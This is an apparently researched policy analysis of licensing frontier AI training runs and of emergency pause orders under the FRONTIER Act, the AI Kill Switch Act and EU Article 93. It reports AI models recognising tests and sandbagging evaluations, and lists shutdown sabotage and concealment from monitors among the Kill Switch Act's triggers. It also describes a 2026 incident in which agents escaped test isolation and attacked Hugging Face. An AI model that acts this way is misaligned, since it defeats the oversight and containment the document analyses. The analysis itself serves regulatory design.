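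Before training, there is no model to experiment on. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that companies could instead supply the planned dates, the expected computation, a description of the training data, including any biological sequences, and the expected level of capability. Computation is an imperfect proxy for risk, as Heim noted in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024), and the expected capability level is only the developer's forecast.

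Supporters argue that officials don't need to predict exactly what a model will be able to do if they can judge whether the developer could contain a model more capable than expected. Officials can inspect the network, try to steal dummy weights, have the developer demonstrate an emergency stop, and check how accurately it forecast its previous model's abilities. A licence based on these checks is feasible, but it certifies only that the run is well contained, not that the model will be safe. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could learn from other forms of AI regulation and from better testing methods before they attempt full approval.

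Officials would also need the skill to carry out the checks. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024) assesses disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and finds that all four raise the same practical problems: government has to decide which body will enforce the rules, keep their scope from growing too broad, and find standards for qualities, such as safety, on which experts do not yet agree.

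The severity of the staffing problem depends largely on how many runs need a licence. If 20 runs a year needed one and three specialists spent two months on each, the authority would need ten full-time specialists. If a lower threshold covered 100 runs, it would need 50. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have let the agency pay many of its staff 150% of the normal government rate. That would help it recruit specialists, but it would still lack the standards it needs.

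### Whether weaker rules would be enough

Lawmakers have mostly chosen lighter measures than requiring approval before training. A consensus is emerging around safety frameworks that developers write and publish, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

The break-ins of 2026 happened despite California's law on published safety frameworks, so such promises are not enough. No American legislature has yet tried a stronger measure short of a licence, such as a general permit that requires 45 days' notice and an inspection before the run starts.

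A licence has an advantage over a general permit when officials have doubts they cannot prove, as with methods and abilities that have no track record. Suppose the developer in the example plans to use a new kind of isolation software that no outsider has tested. A licence would require the developer to show that the software works, whereas a general permit would require the authority to show that it failed to meet a published condition. For a run that resembles earlier runs and uses familiar precautions, an inspection under a general permit would catch most of the same faults.

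### Delay, concentration and discretion

Whether the delay is worth its cost depends mostly on how large a disaster one thinks possible. In the example, a 30-day wait costs $144 million if the chips sit idle. To justify that cost by preventing a $1 billion accident, the review would have to reduce the accident's probability by more than 14 percentage points, which is implausible for most runs. For a $1 trillion disaster, a reduction of about one in 7,000 would be enough. People who agree about everything else can therefore reach opposite conclusions about licensing if they disagree about the worst case.

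Some people see the delay itself as a benefit. New Jersey 101.5 quoted Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to make AI safer. A licensing queue would be a clumsy way to gain that time because it would delay developers according to when they applied, even those with the safest runs. It would also not bind foreign companies training abroad.

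The cost of applying falls more heavily on smaller developers. If an application cost $5 million in staff time and testing, it would add about 1% to the cost of the example run, less than 4% to a run at 10^26 FLOP, and 36% to a run just above ControlAI's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Green-Lowe noted that the 2024 bill exempted open-source projects from application fees, but a fee exemption would not cover the cost of producing the required evidence. A higher threshold would do more than a fee exemption to keep the market open.

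Mowshowitz warned of a different danger, that officials with discretion to consider a company's reputation might lock out newcomers or refuse a permit to someone the government dislikes. This is a realistic concern in the United States, where the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, has accused the Trump administration of using export controls to punish Anthropic. Supporters can answer that an administration willing to punish a company will find other ways to do so without a licensing law, and that a statute can at least require reasons and allow appeals. That answer works only if the statute lists the grounds for refusal and guarantees a licence to every applicant that meets the requirements, which the 2024 bill did not do.

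## Conditions, staged approval and loss of a licence

If a licence contained nothing but permission to train, the authority would make its only decision before the first day of the example run, when it knows least about the model. Conditions let it keep some control as the run produces evidence. A licence can contain:

- requirements to meet before starting, such as showing an inspector that the emergency stop works
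- continuing requirements, such as keeping the weights encrypted
- limits on scope and duration, such as one model, one site and 120 days
- events that trigger a new decision, such as a plan to give the model a web browser

A hold point requires the developer to stop at a set stage during the work and get the authority's agreement before continuing.

A licence condition binds only the licence holder, who can lose the licence for breaking it even if nobody is hurt. General legal duties, such as those under computer crime laws, apply to every developer, licensed or not.

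A regulator can also turn general rules into licence conditions. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016), the official collection of US agency rules, does this for every reactor operating licence, with a long list of rules that includes quality assurance. The distinction between rules and conditions matters less than usual for reactors, because the regulator can revoke a licence for breach of any of its regulations. If AI law copied that wording, a regulator could revoke the licence for a $432 million training run because a form was late.

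### How the United States licenses a reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors in stages. On the older route, a company first gets a construction permit. According to FindLaw, the NRC can issue one before the design is complete if the company has described the main safety features and can reasonably leave the rest for later. The Atomic Energy Act, in the U.S. Code's title *The Public Health and Welfare*, makes the permit expire if the company misses its completion date, unless the NRC extends the date for good cause.

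When the plant is finished, the NRC checks that it matches the application and complies with the law. If it does, the NRC must issue an operating licence unless someone shows good cause against it. During a hearing on that licence, the company can ask to test the reactor at up to 1% of full power, under a rule that FindLaw reproduces. For the example training run, 1% would be about 22 hours, long enough to check the isolation and the logs but far too short to produce a frontier model.

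On this route, a company can spend billions of dollars building a plant it may not be allowed to operate. Congress therefore added a combined licence to the Act in 1992. This licence authorises both construction and operation, but it lists the inspections, tests and analyses the company must perform and the result each must reach. The company may not operate the reactor until the NRC finds that it has met all these criteria.

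The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operation under a combined license* requires a company to tell the NRC when it plans to load fuel, at least 270 days before that date. The NRC must publish a notice at least 180 days before loading, and people whose interests the plant may affect then have 60 days to request a hearing. They must present initial evidence that the plant will not meet a criterion and that this would endanger the public. The NRC can allow interim operation during the hearing if it is satisfied that the public will be safe.

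Southern Nuclear applied for a combined licence for its Vogtle 3 reactor in Georgia in March 2008. The plant had to satisfy 398 sets of inspections, tests and criteria, according to POWER's *Vogtle 3 Gets NRC's Approval to Begin Operation in Significant Regulatory Milestone*, and the NRC did not clear it to operate until August 2022. But the company knew from the day it received the licence what it would have to prove. AI developers would need the same certainty about hold points before signing a contract for 100,000 chips.

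### Rules for shutting down and for making changes

After the NRC has made its finding, the acceptance criteria generally cease to bind the company. Safety then depends on the licence's technical specifications, which set out when operators must shut the reactor down. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* section distinguishes two situations:

- A safety limit protects the barriers that hold back radioactivity, for example by capping the pressure in the cooling system. If the reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it until the NRC agrees.
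- A limiting condition for operation is the lowest level of equipment performance that safe operation needs. If a pump fails and the plant no longer meets this level, the operator must shut down or follow a remedy that the specifications allow. It can resume when it has fixed the problem, without asking the NRC.

These duties can be exact. Under one plant's specifications, available from the NRC, an operator that can't satisfy a limiting condition must begin a hot shutdown immediately and reach cold shutdown within the next 36 hours, unless it can correct the fault.

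An operator that wants to change its plant must apply for a licence amendment if the change would have any of the eight effects listed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*. These include a more than minimal increase in the frequency of a known accident and the possibility of a new type of accident. Otherwise the operator can usually go ahead, but must keep a written evaluation and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. The Code's *Issuance of amendment* requires the NRC to be particularly careful about irreversible consequences when it decides on amendments.

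The NRC has been loosening its rules to speed up reactor building, and in July 2026 it proposed changes to almost every stage of licensing (NRC, 2026). But Part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a new set of rules for all reactor types, still bans operating a reactor under a combined licence until the acceptance criteria are met.

An AI authority could copy these stages but would have to move through them faster. New NRC hearing rules apply to contested cases announced from 3 December 2026. Under these rules, the NRC expects most such cases to end within about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest in under six, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The example run lasts 90 days, so its licence would need decisions within days.

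### Four ways to change or end a licence

| Action | Effect on the example run | May the developer train afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Modification | The terms change, for example to require more tests | Yes, under the new terms |
| Suspension | The run stops for a time | Yes, once the suspension ends |
| Revocation | The licence ends permanently | Only with a new licence |
| Non-renewal | The licence ends on its expiry date | Only with a new licence |

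A law can let a regulator revoke a licence even when the holder has done nothing wrong. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC can revoke a licence for a false statement or a breach, but also if it discovers facts that would have justified refusing the original application. An equivalent rule for AI would let the authority revoke a blameless developer's licence because its model turned out to be far more capable than forecast.

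Revoking a licence does not remove the hazard. After a revocation, the NRC may immediately take back the licensee's nuclear material. In cases of extreme importance to security or public safety, it may enter and operate the plant before following the usual procedures, paying compensation for its use. If an AI authority merely revoked a training licence, the weights would stay on the developer's disks. The licence therefore has to specify in advance whether the developer must delete them or keep them in sealed storage.

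Under the Administrative Procedure Act (5 U.S.C. § 558(c)), a US federal agency must normally warn a licence holder before it starts proceedings to withdraw, suspend, revoke or annul the licence. The agency must tell the holder in writing which facts or conduct may justify the action, and give the holder an opportunity to show that it complies with the law or to correct any violation. The agency can skip both steps if the holder acted wilfully or if public health, interest or safety requires it.

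The warning works well for a problem like an open internet connection, which the developer can close in a minute. But a developer can't easily remove a dangerous ability from a model, and a thief could copy the weights in less than half an hour, so the warning is less suitable there. An authority would often have to rely on the safety exception instead and be ready to defend that choice in court.

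The NRC's procedure shows how an agency can act quickly and still let a licensee defend itself. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Orders* section, a licensee normally has 20 days to answer an order and demand a hearing. If safety requires it or the violation was wilful, the NRC can make the order effective at once. The licensee can then ask the presiding officer to set aside the order's immediate effect by arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". NRC staff have five days to respond and must persuade the officer that there is adequate evidence. The order stays in force in the meantime.

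Section 558(c) does not require a warning before an agency modifies a licence, although the NRC's *Modification and Revocation of Licenses* extends the requirement to modifications of certain nuclear material licences. An AI statute should also require a warning before modifications. Otherwise, an authority could end a training run without revoking the licence, by cutting the computation cap to the amount the developer had already used.

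The section also protects licence holders against slow renewals. If a developer applies for renewal in time and its licence covers a continuing activity, the licence does not expire until the agency decides on the application. An expiry date is therefore an unreliable way to stop a training run. A computation cap should work better, because a renewal application would extend the old licence with its cap unchanged.

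### A specimen licence for the example run

In plain terms, a conditional licence for the example run might provide:

- Scope: the developer may train one model at one named data centre, with no more than 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, within 120 days. The cap is about 3% above the planned total.
- Before starting: the developer demonstrates the emergency stop and the model's isolation to an inspector.
- Security: the developer encrypts the weights, requires two people to approve any copy, and limits traffic leaving the data centre to 10 megabits per second. Copying the model over that connection would take more than 18 days.
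- Hold points: training stops at 6.5 × 10^25, 1.3 × 10^26 and 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP.
- Tests: at each hold point, a copy of the model makes 100 attempts to take control of a simulated company network, and no more than five may succeed. Similar tests cover biological weapons and other dangers.
- Internal use: staff may use the model only for testing until the authority has accepted the final results. They may not have it write the company's software or help train a successor.
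- Surprises: within 24 hours, the developer reports any result outside its forecast, any escape and any sign that the model recognised a test.
- Changes: the developer needs a new decision before it adds tools, opens an internet connection or moves the run.

Before each test, the developer would briefly train the copy to follow instructions and use tools. A model trained only to predict text might otherwise fail because it has not been trained on the format.

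If the authority takes two days over each hold point, the run would proceed as follows.

| Stage | Computation | Calendar day |
|---|---|---|
| First hold point | 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 19 |
| Second hold point | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 40 |
| Third hold point, before reinforcement learning with tools | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 80 |
| End of training | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 96 |

The six idle days would cost $29 million, or about 7% of the planned rent. The authority could reduce this cost by letting text prediction continue during the first two sets of tests, since two more days would add only 5% to the computation already used by day 40. It should require training to stop completely during the third, because reinforcement learning with tools comes next.

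When the developer reports a pass, the licence could treat two days of silence from the authority as agreement. After a failure, the run should stay stopped until the authority agrees to let it resume.

### A failed test on day 40

On day 40 the training software saves a checkpoint and stops. The developer had forecast that the model would succeed in two of 100 break-in attempts, but it succeeds in 12. Even if its true success rate were 5%, a result this high would occur in fewer than one in 100 such tests, so the developer can't plausibly blame bad luck.

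Failing the test is like breaching a reactor's safety limit, so the developer needs the authority's agreement before it restarts. A broken log server would be more like a breach of a limiting condition, and the developer could repair the server and report the fault. Nobody has to order the developer to stop, because the licence never allowed training beyond 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP without a further decision. For the same reason, the authority has a good argument that it is not suspending a licence and owes no warning under section 558(c). The statute should state expressly that the hold is not a suspension, because a developer left waiting for months could argue that it was.

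Without the hold point, the run would continue until the authority stopped it. If the authority gave the developer 20 days to answer before a suspension took effect, the developer could add 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, about half of what the model had received by day 40.

The developer reports the result within 24 hours and seals the checkpoint. Suppose the authority takes a week to decide, at a cost of $34 million in rent. It could order the developer to return to the checkpoint from day 19, which would discard about $90 million of computation. That would help only if the developer changed the data or the method, since the same training would probably produce the same ability again.

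Here the more sensible decision is to modify the licence. The model has had no tools outside the tests and no route to the internet, so the immediate danger is theft. The authority could require a new inspection of the data centre's security, further tests about every nine days, and a separate decision on whether to allow reinforcement learning with tools. It would have grounds to suspend the licence if the inspectors found that the developer could not guard the weights. Revocation would be appropriate if the developer had hidden the result or secretly trained past the hold point. The developer would not then be entitled to a warning, because it had acted wilfully.

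### How far an authority can rely on the tests

Reactor specifications use quantities that instruments can measure and engineers can link to physical damage. Tests of AI models have no comparable basis, and even a well-run test is noisy. A model with a true success rate of 8% would pass the specimen test, which allows at most five successes, about 18% of the time. If the developer could repeat the test once and submit the better score, the chance would rise to about a third. The licence should therefore require the developer to report every attempt.

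A more serious problem is that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from evaluations. Given one transcript from an evaluation and one from ordinary use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the evaluation 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, concluded in February 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Good behaviour during a test is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, so hold points should depend on what a model can do.

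A model can also score below its real ability. In an exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute published in December 2025, one team trained some models to underperform on tests, and another team could not reliably identify them. Further training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the models' full performance. It sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so it was a poor way to detect concealment. This matters less for licensing, because the authority needs to know what a stolen model could do if a thief trained it in the same way.

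A failed test gives the authority much better information than a pass. Test results at a hold point can justify extra precautions, but a pass should not entitle the developer to relax the model's isolation or the security of its weights. The tests need the same isolation as training, since July's break-in at Hugging Face began in an internal test.

Companies have already had to act on inconclusive tests under their own safety frameworks. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of ability, though it had not established this. A licence could adopt the same rule and treat an unclear result as a failure. But companies can rewrite their own frameworks. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable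 safeguards. Under a licence, it would have to ask the authority before making such a change.

### Conditions that age during the run

Algorithmic progress would weaken the computation cap only slightly over a 90-day run. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, the same amount of computation is about 26% more effective at the end of the run than at the start, and the developer benefits only if it changes its methods partway through.

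A test can become obsolete much faster. If someone publishes a new way of attacking company networks on day 30, the simulated network from day 19 may no longer show what the model could do with that knowledge. The licence should therefore define the ability it restricts and leave the details of the test to a schedule that the authority can update, with perhaps ten days' notice before a hold point. A stricter pass mark should require a formal modification, because the developer relied on the original mark when it committed its money.

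The developer's own changes should be divided in a similar way. The developer should be free to replace faulty chips or adjust the learning rate, as long as it records why the change does not affect the safety case. Giving the model a web browser would make a new type of accident possible, so it would need a licence amendment even if the model had passed every test so far.

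## Emergency orders to pause one developer's model

A licence lets an authority stop a run at points fixed in advance, but a danger can appear between two hold points or in a run that needs no licence. Pause orders are meant for those cases. Training can also stop for other reasons, which differ from a pause order in who decides and how the stoppage ends:

- A court issues an injunction. In the United States, a party that wants one before trial must normally show that it will probably win, that it will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that fairness and the public interest favour the order. An agency issues a pause order itself, and the developer has to challenge it afterwards.
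- A revocation permanently ends a licence, so it has no effect on a developer that never needed one.
- A recall takes a product back from customers, and a model in training has none.
- A voluntary pause lasts as long as the company likes, and the company breaks no law by resuming early.

A statute that creates a power to pause should specify what triggers an order, what the authority must find, which activities it can stop, how long the order lasts, when the developer gets a hearing, what ends the order, and the penalty for disobeying it.

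### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act is the most detailed American proposal. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House referred it to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). This discussion uses the July text, which Trahan's rewrite may change.

Section 8, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, gives the Secretary of Commerce power over companies that are developing a frontier model, deploying one or using one internally. The Secretary may halt or limit any of these activities that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The section has no revenue or spending test, so a company could receive an order even if it had never trained another model.

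The trigger is broader than it sounds because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The risk must exist now or soon, but the disaster may be far away. If the example model could help someone build a biological weapon next year, the Secretary could argue that the risk is already present. A judge might reject that reading because it leaves "imminent" with almost no meaning. Congress could settle the point by requiring that the harm be likely to happen before slower procedures could prevent it.

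The Secretary may stop all of an activity or only part of it. An order could bar the developer from giving the model tools but still allow text prediction, or allow training only while the network stays closed. Either would cost far less than leaving 100,000 chips idle. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from storing a model, but the Secretary can suspend only its development, deployment and internal use. If the danger is that thieves will copy a paused model, the Secretary can demand better security as a condition of resuming, but has no clear power to make the developer guard or delete the model's files in the meantime.

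### From a provisional order to a final one

Every pause under section 8 begins with a provisional order, which the Secretary can issue on a preliminary determination. The Secretary must first notify the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to allow this. The order must name the model, describe the dangerous practice and state what would end the pause. If the developer could remove the danger, the order must also explain how.

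In the timetable below, the developer waits until the last day to request a hearing, and the Secretary uses all the time allowed.

| Days after the developer receives the order | Event | Rent paid for idle chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect | None |
| 10 | Last day to request a hearing | $48 million |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary's decision after the hearing | $192 million |
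| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final order | $216 million |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it | $648 million |

According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, provisional orders last 45 days, but under the bill's text they can end sooner, because they also lapse seven days after the Secretary decides the hearing. A developer that requests a hearing on the first day should have a decision within 30 days, so its pause would last at most 37 days instead of 45, and it would save $38 million in rent.

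Fixing the problem could end the order even sooner. The developer can apply to have the order lifted at any time, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift the order if the developer has met the stated criteria or if lifting it would no longer create an imminent catastrophic risk. A specific order, such as "close the connection on server 12", would therefore be much easier to end than a broad one, such as "make the model safe".

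At the hearing, the Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies the same low standard to orders that take effect immediately. The standard requires roughly enough trustworthy information to convince a reasonably cautious person. The Secretary makes the final decision, so the developer has to persuade the official who issued the order that it was a mistake. Whether this procedure satisfies constitutional due process is a separate question.

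A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the finding must include a technical assessment that uses them. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals, so the Secretary could prevent one model from using the chips for years.

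The deadlines also put pressure on the government. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force, and may not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. If officials don't issue a final order within 45 days, the developer can resume training. This prevents them from repeatedly renewing a provisional pause, but it gives them only about six weeks to analyse a model they may never have seen before.

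Except on constitutional claims, courts may not review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. The developer can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within 10 days. The pause continues unless the judge suspends it, and the judge may overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the developer never gets ordinary court review of a pause that may have cost it $216 million in rent. The public might not hear of that pause either, because the Secretary only has to publish final orders, though four congressional committees would receive a copy of the order within three days.

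### Who must obey, and which models an order covers

An order binds the developer, its affiliates and their successors, as well as anyone else who knows about it and joins in the suspended activity. The Secretary can't address an order to a compute provider as such, but a provider that received a copy and kept the chips running for the developer would risk the same penalties.

A developer can't escape an order by altering the model, because the order also covers versions made by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, compression or merging with another model. It extends to later models trained in substantial part on the paused model's output, weights or internal representations. For example, the developer would have to stop training a smaller model on text generated by the paused one.

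The rule on derived models does not automatically cover a smaller model that the developer finished before the order arrived, though the Secretary can name that model in the order. The rule also does little to stop an unrelated company from training on output it collected earlier from the paused model, because the order binds that company only if it acts together with the developer.

The maximum civil penalty is $10 million per violation per day, about twice the example's daily rent. If the developer received an order on day 40 and trained for the remaining 50 days anyway, the penalty for one continuing violation could reach $500 million, more than the run costs. Anyone who wilfully breaks an order, or induces someone else to break it, could also go to prison for up to 10 years. The Attorney General could obtain an injunction by proving a violation, without having to show irreparable harm.

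Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An action taken outside the section would be unenforceable, and a developer could sue over it. This would protect companies from improvised orders and from pressure that has the same effect, but it would prevent another agency from acting if the Secretary of Commerce refused to. This limit would not bind the states, and the bill's list of state laws it would displace covers transparency, audits and incident reporting, but not pause orders.

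### Stopping the example run on day 10

After 10 days, the example run has used about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so on a literal reading the Secretary could not pause the run until day 29.

The Secretary could reply that the power covers a model's development, which must include the time before it is complete. The bill also treats a company as a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training of" a frontier model. The developer could answer that the literal reading still gives these words a purpose, because they cover the 61 days of training after the example run passes 10^26. It could add that courts narrowly interpret laws with criminal penalties, and that the bill lacks California's wording on intent.

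The developer's reading fits the wording better, but no court could rule on it while the order was provisional. The Secretary could therefore probably stop the run on day 10 and keep it stopped for up to 45 days. After that, the government's legal position would be weak. The pause would have kept the model below the threshold, so a judge could set aside the final order on the ground that it did not concern a frontier model.

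The answer changes if the run starts from an existing foundation model, because the bill adds the computation used to produce that model to the computation used to modify it. If the developer began with a model trained on 8 × 10^25 FLOP, the total would pass 10^26 on the sixth day, and the Secretary could clearly act on day 10.

For a training run that starts from random parameters, Congress needs to close the gap by counting a model's planned or forecast computation from the first day.

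### Shutdown orders under the AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) focuses on systems already in use. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a system from producing answers, cut off users, suspend individual accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order proportionate action after determining that one of these incidents had occurred outside structured testing:

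- the system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage
- it concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

Unlike Section 8, which allows an order because of a risk, this bill requires an incident to have already happened, though it can be a minor one. Under a literal reading, a customer-service program that kept offering refunds against its operator's wishes might count as a loss of control. In such a case, the main protection against an excessive order is the proportionality requirement.

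The bill covers systems whose development used computation worth more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices, whatever the developer paid. The company must also sell access to the technology and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A new model would have no revenue from the year before, so it could fall outside the law unless it counted as the same technology as its predecessor. The Secretary could change these definitions by rule.

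The example run would be outside the bill because nobody sells access to the model yet. Training is also missing from the list of actions an order "may include", although that wording could perhaps allow actions not on the list. A company already covered because of an older product might be ordered to stop training its next version, but it would have a good argument that the bill concerns only the product.

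A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would be treated as denied. The company could petition a federal appeals court as soon as it received the order, much earlier than under section 8. The bill sets no expiry date for orders and no criteria for lifting them. A company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

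The bill's sponsors are Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for mandatory kill switches but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a company that received a shutdown order from Homeland Security could argue that the order really concerned an imminent catastrophic risk and was therefore unenforceable under section 8. Congress could prevent this conflict by adding a reference to section 8 to the AI Kill Switch Act.

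### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

Unlike the two American bills, Article 93 of the EU AI Act is in force. It lets the European Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after it has evaluated the model and found a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make the provider's promises binding.

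Despite the word "request", a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

| Element | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Pending | Pending | In force |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | European Commission |
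| Trigger | Present or impending catastrophic risk | An incident that has occurred | A need for compliance, or for action on a model or its risks |
| Activities it can stop | Development, deployment and internal use | Operation of and access to a system; training is not named | Supply on the European market; whether it can stop training is disputed |
| Duration | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | None stated | None stated |
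| Grounds for lifting | Stated criteria met, or risk gone | None stated | None stated, though binding commitments can close a case |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million a day, and prison for wilful violations | $20 million a day | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

By day 10, the example run would be above the European compute threshold, but withdrawing or recalling the model would achieve nothing because it has no users. The Commission could cite its guidelines on pre-training to argue that pausing the run is a measure to reduce risk. The developer would cite the Act's exemption for development. Even if the Commission won that argument, it would first have to evaluate a half-trained model, and Article 93 has no special procedure for emergencies.

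### How each law would have applied to the Hugging Face breach

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, which evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Broadband Breakfast reported that the agents' test prompted models to pursue advanced ways of exploiting computer systems. METR believed that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

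No official could have stopped this attack with a pause order, since even OpenAI did not know that it was responsible until a week after the attack ended. An order could only have reduced the chance of another attack. The government would have needed prompt information to do that, so the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting deadline would have been more useful than the AI Kill Switch Act's 15-day deadline.

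Section 8 would probably have covered the unreleased model that played the largest part in the breach. The section applies to internal use and has no exception for tests, and a frontier model built in 2026 is likely to have used more than 10^26 operations. It is less clear that the Secretary could have shown a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Even if the breach itself did far less harm, the Secretary could have argued that a second intrusion might spread malicious code to the many companies that download models and software from Hugging Face. OpenAI could have answered that it had contained the agents by 20 July and that the danger was over. A restriction on running such tests with any route to the internet would have been easier to defend than a halt to all work on the model.

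The AI Kill Switch Act is poorly suited to this case, although Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. The bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, and this one began in a test. Homeland Security could argue that the exception ended when the agents left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the unreleased model would still not meet the bill's customer and revenue requirements, because OpenAI was not selling it. If released models also took part, the department could perhaps have shut those down, a serious loss for their users, but it would have had no power over the unreleased model, which played the largest role.

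Article 93 has a similar problem. The Commission could have used it to ask OpenAI to restrict models on the European market, but the article would have covered the internal model only if that model counted as on the market, which is disputed. The Commission also could not yet fine providers in July.

Members of Congress drew different conclusions from the breach. When the FRONTIER Act was introduced, its Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin said that such incidents should not stay "behind closed doors", according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a month later, the Democratic co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for new language on containing models. Containment rules would have done more than a pause power in this case, because they apply before an attack begins.

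### Stopping work in mines and other workplaces

Under the US Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, an inspector who finds an imminent danger in a mine must order the operator to withdraw people from the affected area. The Act defines an imminent danger as a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before anyone can correct it. People may return only when an inspector decides the danger has gone. The operator can challenge the order afterwards before an independent commission.

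An inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which covers most other American workplaces, can't close a factory. The inspector warns the workers and asks the employer to remove the danger. If the employer refuses, the Department of Labor has to ask a federal court for an order. In an urgent case, the judge can issue an order before hearing from the employer, but that order lasts no more than five days.

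Mine inspectors can often decide quickly because they can measure methane or see an unsupported roof. Some AI dangers are equally plain, such as a model attacking another company's server or a forbidden internet connection. A law could let an official on duty order the developer to disconnect the model immediately in such cases. If the model were still being trained on text prediction, the chips could keep running, so the order would cost the developer almost nothing. A claim that a model's abilities make a catastrophe likely is much harder to check. For a long pause on that ground, early review of the evidence by an independent judge would be a useful protection, which the court procedure for ordinary workplaces provides and section 8 does not.

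Mining law also lets the people needed to correct the danger stay in the mine. Section 8 allows similar exceptions but doesn't require them. A blanket ban on internal use could stop the developer's staff from running the tests that would show whether the model is safe, so every order should permit isolated testing and repairs.

### Clinical holds and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Food and Drug Administration can impose a clinical hold on a drug study by telephone and then has 30 days to explain it in writing. A hold can cover all or part of the study and, unlike a pause under section 8, doesn't expire. The FDA must respond within 30 days after the company has answered all its objections, but the study can't restart until the agency agrees.

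In September 2020, AstraZeneca paused trials of its Covid-19 vaccine worldwide after a participant in Britain fell ill. The British trial resumed within a week, but the American one did not restart until 23 October, almost seven weeks after the pause began. An open-ended hold gives the company a strong reason to supply information quickly, but it also lets a cautious agency extend the hold without ever having to justify it. For a $432 million training run, a hold with an expiry date is the better rule.

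The Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when an authority waits to ground an aircraft. The first crash, in Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots how to respond to the suspected fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The second crash, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people.

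China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the EU did so on 12 March. The FAA said that same day that it had no basis for a grounding, then ordered one on 13 March after satellite data and wreckage evidence suggested the two flights had followed a similar course. The American order lasted 20 months.

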